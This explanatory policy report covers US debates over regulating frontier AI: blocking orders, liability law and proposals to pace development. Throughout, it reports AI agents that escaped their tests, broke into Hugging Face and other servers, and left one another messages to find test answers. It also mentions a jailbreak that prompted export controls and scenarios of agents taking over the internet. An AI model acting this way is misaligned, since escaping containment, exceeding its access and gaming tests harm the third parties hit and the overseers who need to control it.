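In June 2026, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models, alongside a legislative proposal from Anthropic. Under his version of the aviation model, an outside tester would assess every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

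Amodei would restrict the power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. The 2024 bill did not cover the fourth danger, and testing for it would mean examining what a model can do inside the company that built it. His essay does not settle whose view should prevail when the tests are inconclusive.

### The export-control letter of June 12

That same month, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without any such process. On June 12, the company received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own employees and people living in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

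Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had published neither its order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's account.

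Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the department gave for the controls. One is a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

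The law firm considers the use of both grounds novel. The department had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet without receiving its code is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now. The regulation also concerns particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

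On June 26 the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it removed the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the length of the standoff at 18 days. During the standoff, Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also said that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*.

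The episode shows that the government can already take a leading model off the market within hours, at least until a court objects, but also that export law is poorly suited to this. The order stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell who was American. A developer that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to use the models to attack a hospital.

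Testing before release had not prevented the confrontation either. Anthropic says the US government was among those who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. But nobody had agreed beforehand what result would justify a recall. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak justified one, developers could release almost no models, because no developer can rule jailbreaks out. The company still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute made the process transparent and fair.

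### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives offers such a process. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary served an order on Summit, the hypothetical chatbot company, on March 1, the case would run as follows:

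1. The order takes effect on March 1. The secretary must normally have given Summit a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but may skip both if the danger is too urgent.
2. Summit has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. There the secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
3. If Summit asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by April 10.
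4. On April 15, after 45 days, the provisional order lapses unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one.
5. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that moment.

Unless it had a constitutional claim, Summit would have to wait for a final order before going to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A company that ignored an order could have to pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

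These rules are much better than the June letter. The government must state its reasons, say what would end the order and notify Congress within three days. The order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the blocked model's answers, so Summit couldn't avoid the order by distilling the blocked model into a smaller one.

However, the secretary would choose the hearing officer, so the same official would in effect bring the case and judge it. A provisional order could also keep a model off the market for 45 days, more than twice as long as the June controls lasted, before a judge could assess the evidence.

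The bill also defines "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, so it can be imminent even if the disaster is years away. A secretary could argue that a model that might help someone build a weapon in three years presents that risk today.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop a secretary from using an export letter to avoid the hearing. But this rule applies only if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. The June letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future administration could cite the same reason and argue that Section 8 did not apply.

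### What senators have proposed since July

Also in July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed making early access compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). If the government sought only the minimum penalty, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose less than 0.1% of its daily revenue by refusing.

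The bill text from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) covers any model, regardless of computing power, that performs well or could be modified to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. A definition based on ability makes more sense here than in a rule for training, because a model three weeks from release already exists and can be tested. But the developer would have to judge whether its own model was dangerous enough to report. Handing over the weights would let officials test the model without the company watching, but it would also create a second copy that foreign spies could steal.

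Warner tried again in September with a bill for an AI Safety Board that would have had 45 days' access. Opponents blocked it in the Senate on September 29, the day company leaders signed the White House Accord.

The September talks between Ted Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar aimed at a stronger rule, under which developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would put part of the burden on developers, though products could still go on sale by default. The government could also block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had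 published no text, and Stan reported that they were divided over who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts.

Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework on October 7. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) describes six principles, including mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. Continuous testing would suit AI better than a single check before launch, because users find new jailbreaks and developers keep changing their models. Although the framework is not a bill, its principles may matter more than texts Republicans wrote this year, because Cantwell is in line to chair the committee in January. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*,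 accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state law.

The November outline from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office is also not yet a bill. How much any of these plans would restrain developers depends on details that only the full text of a bill can settle, such as who must prove what and how long an order lasts.

### When a delay is worth its cost

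Blocking powers prevent some disasters, but they delay safe models and sometimes ban them by mistake. A review pays for itself if

*p × d × H > D + (1 − p) × f × F*

where *p* is the chance that the model would cause a disaster if released, *d* is the chance that testing catches it, and *H* is the harm avoided. On the other side, *D* is the cost of delaying every model, *f* is the share of safe models that officials wrongly block, and *F* is the cost of each such mistake.

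Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. Each month of delay costs the developer and its customers $1 billion, and a wrongly blocked model stays off the market for six months, at a cost of $6 billion. Take a one-month review that catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100:

- The benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion.
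- The cost is $1 billion for the delay plus 0.99 × 0.05 × $6 billion, or about $1.3 billion in all.

The review therefore has a net cost of about $0.8 billion per model. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 20, the benefit would be $2.5 billion and the review would be well worth having.

The table applies the same method to three designs. All the figures are invented, but they reflect how each power would work. Officials who must prove a model is dangerous before blocking it will miss more of the dangerous models and block fewer of the safe ones.

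| Design | Delay for every model | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly blocked | Worth having if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alongside the company's own checks, plus emergency orders | None | 30% | 1% | 1 in 500 |
| One-month review with a power to ban | 1 month | 50% | 5% | 1 in 39 |
| Three-month prior approval | 3 months | 70% | 15% | 1 in 18 |

Prior approval catches the most dangerous models, but it also delays every safe one. For a country that already had early testing and emergency orders, moving to prior approval would make sense only if the chance of disaster were above about 1 in 11, because those measures would already catch some of the same models.

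The answer depends mainly on the chance of disaster, because informed people disagree about it by a factor of a hundred or more, while better testing could at most double a 50% detection rate. With a perfect test, the one-month review would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were at least 1 in 77, instead of 1 in 39. Legislators have little control over that chance, but they can shorten the review. Cutting it to a week while keeping the imperfect test would lower the break-even chance to about 1 in 95, slightly lower than a perfect test would.

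The size of the disaster matters almost as much. For a $1 trillion disaster, the one-month review would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were at least about 1 in 385. But blocking a model may prevent much less than the full harm. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model six months later, blocking the first one only delays the danger. If defenders can use that time to prevent half the damage from a $100 billion disaster, the chance of disaster must be at least about 1 in 19 for the review to be worthwhile.

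Open-weight models justify a longer wait before release than other models. An emergency order can stop a model that runs on the developer's own servers, as Anthropic showed when it switched off two of its models in one evening. Such an order cannot recall published weights, so officials have to find any danger in an open-weight model before release. A law could require a review before weights are published and rely on emergency orders for all other models, though this would put a heavier burden on developers who give their models away.

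### Could a president use the power against enemies?

Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic in June, based on the Pentagon's naming the company a supply chain risk in February. Nobody outside government could confirm or refute this, because the order was secret. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from a group of security researchers, accepted that countries may regulate their companies but called for a more transparent process.

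A blocking statute can make abuse harder. Section 8 requires written reasons, and if the department has published relevant testing methods, the secretary must apply them before making the finding that supports a final order. The secretary also can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. It would be easier for an administration to punish a company under the present law, with its secret letters.

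The bill still leaves the decision to one political appointee, the secretary, who must consult the new under secretary for AI security but may ignore the advice. The secretary would also appoint that under secretary, whereas the 2024 bill required the president to nominate one and the Senate to confirm the nominee. Letting a judge review a provisional order within a week or two would be a simple improvement.

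The secretary could also show favouritism by not acting against a friend. The secretary "may" issue an emergency order but never has to, and under Section 8 nobody can force a decision when an auditor has reported a dangerous model. Requiring the secretary to answer each such report in writing, with a copy to Congress, would at least make inaction visible.

Prior approval is riskier because an official can hurt a company just by delaying its application. The usual remedy is a deadline after which the developer may release the model, but an understaffed agency might then let through models it had never examined.

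### Does the government know enough to judge?

Government weapons scientists know some things that companies don't, such as which steps in making a pathogen or a bomb are hardest, and they can't put that knowledge in a public test. The government is weaker at almost everything else. CAISI's budget of up to $10 million would pay for about 25 specialists at the $400,000 salaries used in the earlier example, leaving nothing for computing power. The 2024 bill would have authorized $50 million and let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal rules on federal pay.

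Money alone won't produce the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists parts of a testing regime that do not yet exist, including agreed evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors, and estimates that developing them will take several years.

This is a strong argument against prior approval today. An agency without good tests would have to approve models it didn't understand or hold back models it couldn't prove unsafe. It is a weaker argument against early access, because officials would use that access to learn how to build the tests. It also doesn't rule out emergency orders in cases that are clear without an advanced evaluation, such as when a model has been breaking into other companies' servers.

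### Models that never go on sale

The 2024 bill defined release as giving access to someone outside the company, and Warner's July bill would start its timeline when a model is introduced into commerce, so neither would have required a test of OpenAI's experimental agents before they broke into Hugging Face.

In a September letter to the Senate, advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Like Amodei, the groups wanted binding standards. They also insisted that government, not the companies, should set them.

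Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers internal use. But an emergency order depends on someone telling the secretary about the danger, and OpenAI was slow to trace the break-in to its models. Even with prompt warning, the secretary would have needed to show that the risk was catastrophic. The agents' administrator access at Hugging Face might have supported that argument, but the damage they did would not have.

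Requiring approval before internal use would close the gap, but it would slow research directly, because developers train many experimental versions of a model and would have to wait a month for each. The argument about competition with China is strongest against rules that slow research. A less burdensome rule would require an inspection of the test environment instead of the model. Before a developer first let a powerful new model act on its own, an inspector would confirm that the environment had no open internet connection, that someone was watching the logs and that staff knew how to shut the model down. That inspection could take days instead of a month, and it would have targeted the configuration errors behind most of the 2026 break-ins.

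## Would making developers pay for harm work better than rules set in advance?

Audits, inspections and blocking orders all require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Liability leaves the developer to choose which tests to run, and the prospect of huge damages gives it a reason to find out what could go wrong.

The Trump administration favours this approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best assured when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, think existing liability law would do more than new rules. Legal experts interviewed in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) doubt that existing law is strong enough.

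### What a victim has to prove today

Tort law, the law of injuries, comes mostly from state courts. If an experimental agent escaped from a developer's test and wiped a hospital's records, the hospital would probably sue for negligence and have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The hospital would therefore have to identify a precaution that the developer skipped, but the evidence is inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls this an "impossible burden".

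If the developer took every reasonable precaution and the agent escaped anyway, the hospital gets nothing. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. By contrast, if an employee wrongfully damages someone's property in the course of the job, the employer usually pays, however well it supervised the employee. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it commits no legal wrong for which the developer could automatically be liable. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody legally responsible.

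Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. The plaintiff often has to describe a safer design that the seller could reasonably have used. Product liability may work against a chatbot on sale to the public, but it is poorly suited to the 2026 break-ins because many of the agents were research models that nobody had bought.

Courts also apply strict liability, or responsibility without proof of carelessness, to a few abnormally dangerous activities. For example, a company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for a neighbour's broken foundations even if it did everything right. It is an open question whether testing a frontier model belongs in that category.

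Under any of these theories, the victim must also prove causation. Causation was easy to show in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, and METR later traced the attack to about 700 of them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Proving it would be much harder if an anonymous criminal had used several models and kept no records.

A developer may also not be liable when someone else deliberately uses its model to commit a crime, because the crime can break the legal chain between the developer and the harm unless the developer should have foreseen it. The Institute for Law & AI told senators that existing law would therefore do too little to make developers prevent malicious use. A developer can foresee in general that some customers will try to write malicious software, but courts have not settled how much it must do to stop them.

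### What the courts have decided

The best-known American ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. She sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue, including a product liability claim, but limited that claim to defects in the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. Garcia and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

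OpenAI won a defamation case in the same month as the Florida ruling. The radio host Mark Walters had sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge rejected his claim, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the story. Walters also had not shown that OpenAI was careless. But in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users know they should check such answers.

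In another type of pending case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI responded that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. In December, Bexis (2025), a critic of new federal liability rules, noted that no court had yet decided whether a chatbot's developer was liable for this kind of harm.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, or that nobody could have foreseen it. The state's suit against OpenAI over Hugging Face may produce the first important ruling on an escaped agent, but it relies on nuisance and unfair competition law, so it may not settle what a private victim has to prove.

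### Shavell's four questions

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that whether the threat of lawsuits works better than rules set in advance depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when the company knows more than the regulator, because the company can then choose the cheapest precautions. Frontier developers know far more about their models than officials do. But they know less than the case for liability requires, since the 2026 break-ins surprised OpenAI and Anthropic too, and government scientists know more than the companies about some biological and nuclear dangers. The answer to Shavell's first question therefore supports liability for most AI harms, but less clearly for weapons.

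The ability to pay matters because a company can lose no more than it has. Take a developer worth $50 billion and the earlier safeguard, which costs $70 million and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of $100 billion in harm:

- Society avoids an expected loss of $100 million, so the safeguard is worth buying.
- The developer would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, so its own expected saving is only $50 million.
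- It therefore loses $20 million by buying the safeguard, even if victims always win in court.

The gap widens as the harm grows. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the safeguard is worth $1 billion to society but still only $50 million to the developer. Google and Meta are worth far more than $50 billion, so a $100 billion judgment might well deter them. But much of the value of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic comes from investors' hopes of future profit, which would shrink after a catastrophe, when victims would need compensation.

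A developer may also never face a lawsuit. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, and a victim who does notice may not be able to identify the model. If victims could trace the harm to the $50 billion developer only half the time, its expected saving from the safeguard would fall from $50 million to $25 million. Requiring developers to log what their agents do would help victims trace the harm, so even a system based on lawsuits needs some regulation.

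Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only after something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive. The research organization RAND estimated that people injured by asbestos received about 42 cents of each dollar spent on the litigation. Regulating frontier AI also costs little compared with regulating most industries, because there are so few developers. Supervision costing $100 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one $100 billion disaster every thousand years.

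Shavell concluded that society should normally use both lawsuits and rules set in advance. For frontier AI, his framework implies using lawsuits for harms that victims can trace to a company and that the company can pay for, and rules for the catastrophes that frontier bills are meant to prevent.

### Strict liability and its limits

Weil and others want to change injury law so that it handles large AI risks better. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes that would make companies liable for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

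Strict liability is the most popular reform among supporters of tougher law. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University recommended it at a Senate hearing on September 30, although he also praised the flexibility of existing law, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under strict liability, the hospital in the example would no longer have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. The developer would also have a reason to invent new safeguards, because it would pay for the harm even if no court could have known to demand them.

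This is a good rule for a developer's own tests, which it controls completely and its neighbours never agreed to. It is less fair when a customer deliberately misuses a model, and harsher still on open-weight developers, who would remain responsible for copies they could not update or recall. A start-up might stop publishing its models, while a larger company could absorb the cost.

Strict liability also doesn't solve the problem of inability to pay. It makes lawsuits easier to win, but the $50 billion developer still can't pay more than $50 billion, so it still skips the $70 million safeguard.

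### Charging for near misses

Weil's 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes getting around this by making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was risking a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, to the award for that accident.

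Suppose a developer worth $50 billion contains its agents poorly, creating a 1-in-10 chance of an incident costing $10 million and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 million from the small incident and $100 million from the catastrophe. Because the developer can't pay more than it is worth, its expected liability for the catastrophe is only $50 million. To make up the other $50 million, a court would have to add $500 million to the damages for the small incident, which has a 1-in-10 chance of happening. The developer's expected liability would then equal the full $101 million of expected harm, and it would save money by buying a $70 million safeguard that removed both risks.

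This is a clever answer to the bankruptcy problem, and it is designed for cases like the 2026 break-ins. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe that did not happen, which nobody can measure. If the jury thought the chance was 1 in 10,000, the right addition would be $50 million, but if it thought the chance was 1 in 100, the right addition would be $5 billion. Developers would also have a much stronger reason to conceal small incidents.

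American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. The award in the example is 50 times the compensation.

### Compulsory insurance

Congress could instead make developers insure against harm they couldn't pay for themselves. If the $50 billion developer had to buy cover for the next $50 billion of damage, an insurer that put the risk at 1 in 1,000 would charge a premium of at least $50 million. The insurer would waive that premium if the developer bought the safeguard. The developer would then save $50 million on insurance and $50 million on its own expected losses, so it would spend the $70 million on the safeguard.

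There is good evidence from outside AI that requiring companies to cover the harm they cause can reduce it. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil producers obtain bonds or insurance against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the industry immediately, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. Insurers in Texas could estimate the risk from thousands of wells and many past accidents, but they would have to guess for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers and has caused no catastrophes.

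Insurers seem reluctant to cover AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build an AI insurance market, partly because businesses may hesitate to use AI if nobody will insure them. Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Federal law now requires each reactor operator to buy $500 million of private cover, and after a serious accident all the operators would contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. That pool would pay for only about a sixth of a $100 billion disaster, and the law limits the industry's liability for the rest.

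### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects companies that meet a condition from some lawsuits. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally offered a safe harbour to developers that obtained a certificate from a state-approved private body. A certified developer would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

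The offer could attract developers to a voluntary audit scheme and let them know in advance what counts as reasonable care. But it would remove their reason to do anything the certificate didn't require. If an engineer noticed a new danger that a $1 million change could fix, the company would save nothing in expected damages by making the change. For this reason, Shavell argued against treating compliance with a rule as a complete defence.

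A weaker version would be more sensible. Certification could protect a developer from punitive damages, or count as evidence of care that a victim could rebut. The company would still pay for harm from the new danger if it had known about the danger and ignored it.

### The bills in Congress

No federal AI liability bill has become law. Several proposals would make lawsuits easier, and others would protect developers. Stan reported on Senate talks about a duty of care, which could also affect liability.

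| Proposal | Main change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Treats AI systems as products | Introduced in September 2025 |
| CLAIM Act | Makes developers pay for harm by agents even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Extends hacking law to careless developers and reckless users | Announced in September 2026 |
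| RISE Act | Protects some developers when licensed professionals use their tools | Introduced in June 2025 |

Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to congress.wiki's *S. 2937* (2025), it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. The bill would allow claims for negligent design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product, plus a strict liability claim for unreasonably dangerous defects. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a business using the AI could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent.

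The bill might also cover an escaped research agent, because its definition of a developer includes someone who makes a product for their own commercial use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Lawyers could still argue over whether an unreleased model under test is in commercial use. The hospital would also have to show that the agent was defective, even under the bill's strict liability.

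Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) deals with agents more directly. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Hugging Face was such a third party, with no contract to rely on and no say in OpenAI's test. Trahan has released the bill only as a draft, and a future version could change who pays and when. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported that Democrats were preparing liability legislation for the new Congress in November.

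Hawley announced his bill on reckless design with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on September 29. On October 1, Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it. The bill would amend the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Murphy said executives might go to prison.

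The threat of prison partly answers the bankruptcy problem, because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to the company's creditors. The bill also fits the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing about it, and a court could focus on whether letting the test continue after the June alert was reasonable. But the bill covers only hacking, so a developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen would still face the old rules on misuse.

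Proposals to protect developers from liability usually concern misuse by others. According to The Fulcrum, the White House's March framework opposes both holding developers liable for third-party misuse and open-ended rules that could lead to excessive lawsuits. Protecting developers makes sense for ordinary crimes, since they cannot examine every customer's motives. But complete immunity would go too far, because a developer may be able to block thousands of dangerous requests with one cheap filter, while victims have no comparable way to protect themselves.

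The RISE Act, from the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, is narrower. It would protect a developer when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses its tool, and only if the developer publishes the main facts about the model's design, PYMNTS reports. A doctor with that information can judge when to distrust the tool. The bill would have little effect on escaped agents, because they would harm people directly, without a professional as intermediary.

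### Can a lawsuit prevent anything?

Critics of relying on liability point out that courts act only after someone has been harmed. Garcia's son died in February 2024, and the case ended nearly two years later without a finding of fault. If a pathogen leaked, a remedy that came two years later would be almost useless.

Defenders answer that liability influences developers before any harm occurs, because they fear having to pay, and that it covers dangers no official has thought of. In early 2026 hardly anyone would have written a rule against agents leaving one another messages and then breaking into a website to look for test answers. But a developer that expected to pay for any damage would have had a reason to watch for all kinds of strange behaviour.

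The argument for liability is convincing for a harm of $10 million or even $1 billion, which a frontier developer can afford to pay for but would much rather avoid. It fails for a catastrophe whose damages are several times what the company could pay, because the company would pay no more if the disaster were ten times worse. It also depends on managers taking seriously a risk that may not materialize until they have left.

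Lawmakers can combine liability and rules, using each where the other is weak. They could require specific precautions against mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, and make developers strictly liable for damage caused by their own tests. A developer whose agent wiped a hospital's records during a test would then be liable even if it had passed an audit. A developer worth $50 billion would have to buy the $70 million safeguard whether or not it expected to survive the lawsuit.

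## Should the law slow or stop the most advanced AI development?

Audits, blocking orders and lawsuits deal with particular models or accidents, and otherwise leave developers free to advance as fast as they can. Some people think the speed itself is dangerous, because safety research and lawmaking can't keep up with it. Their proposals have four different aims:

| Aim | What the law would restrict | When the restriction would end |
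|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Using a powerful new model to help build its successor | After a set wait, which starts again with each model |
| Pause | All development of the most advanced models | When safety rules are ready |
| Ban on superintelligence | Building AI above a certain level of ability | Never, or only once scientists agree that it is safe |
| International agreement | Whatever the signatory countries decide | When those countries agree to end it |

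People in the industry often talk about "pacing". *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines this as choosing how fast AI develops, and slowing down when further acceleration would overwhelm society's institutions. Leicht considers a pause a blunder because the country might have to resume later from a worse position. But Leicht warns that nobody has settled how pacing would work, so policymakers in a hurry may adopt a flawed version.

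### How far AI already builds AI

Companies have used AI models for years to filter training data and make their chips run more efficiently. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person taking part or understanding the result. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "full RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. Amodei says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

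Current practice lies in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the amount of code can grow much faster than useful research. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said in the autumn that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

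Supporters of a legal limit on the pace of AI development worry that a company will start building the next model before anyone has understood the last one. A hidden fault in the earlier model could then carry over to its successor, which people would be even less able to check.

### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

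The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the world lacks such tools, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want it to be possible to slow development, but not that they support any particular bill.

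Pachocki went further a few weeks later. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Amodei's September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei accepts that it did little damage, but fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is his own judgment, with no calculation behind it in the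 paper, but readers can check the timing by September 2027.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense, because the models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them. Today's models do both, and he believes another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

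He proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry should not police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that was winning the race.

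### The five principles

The second essay, published on November 30, gives much more of the job to government. Amodei outlines a law with five elements, which Lifland and others have since quoted and discussed:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
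3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would slow development more generally, preferably by stopping models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

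Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

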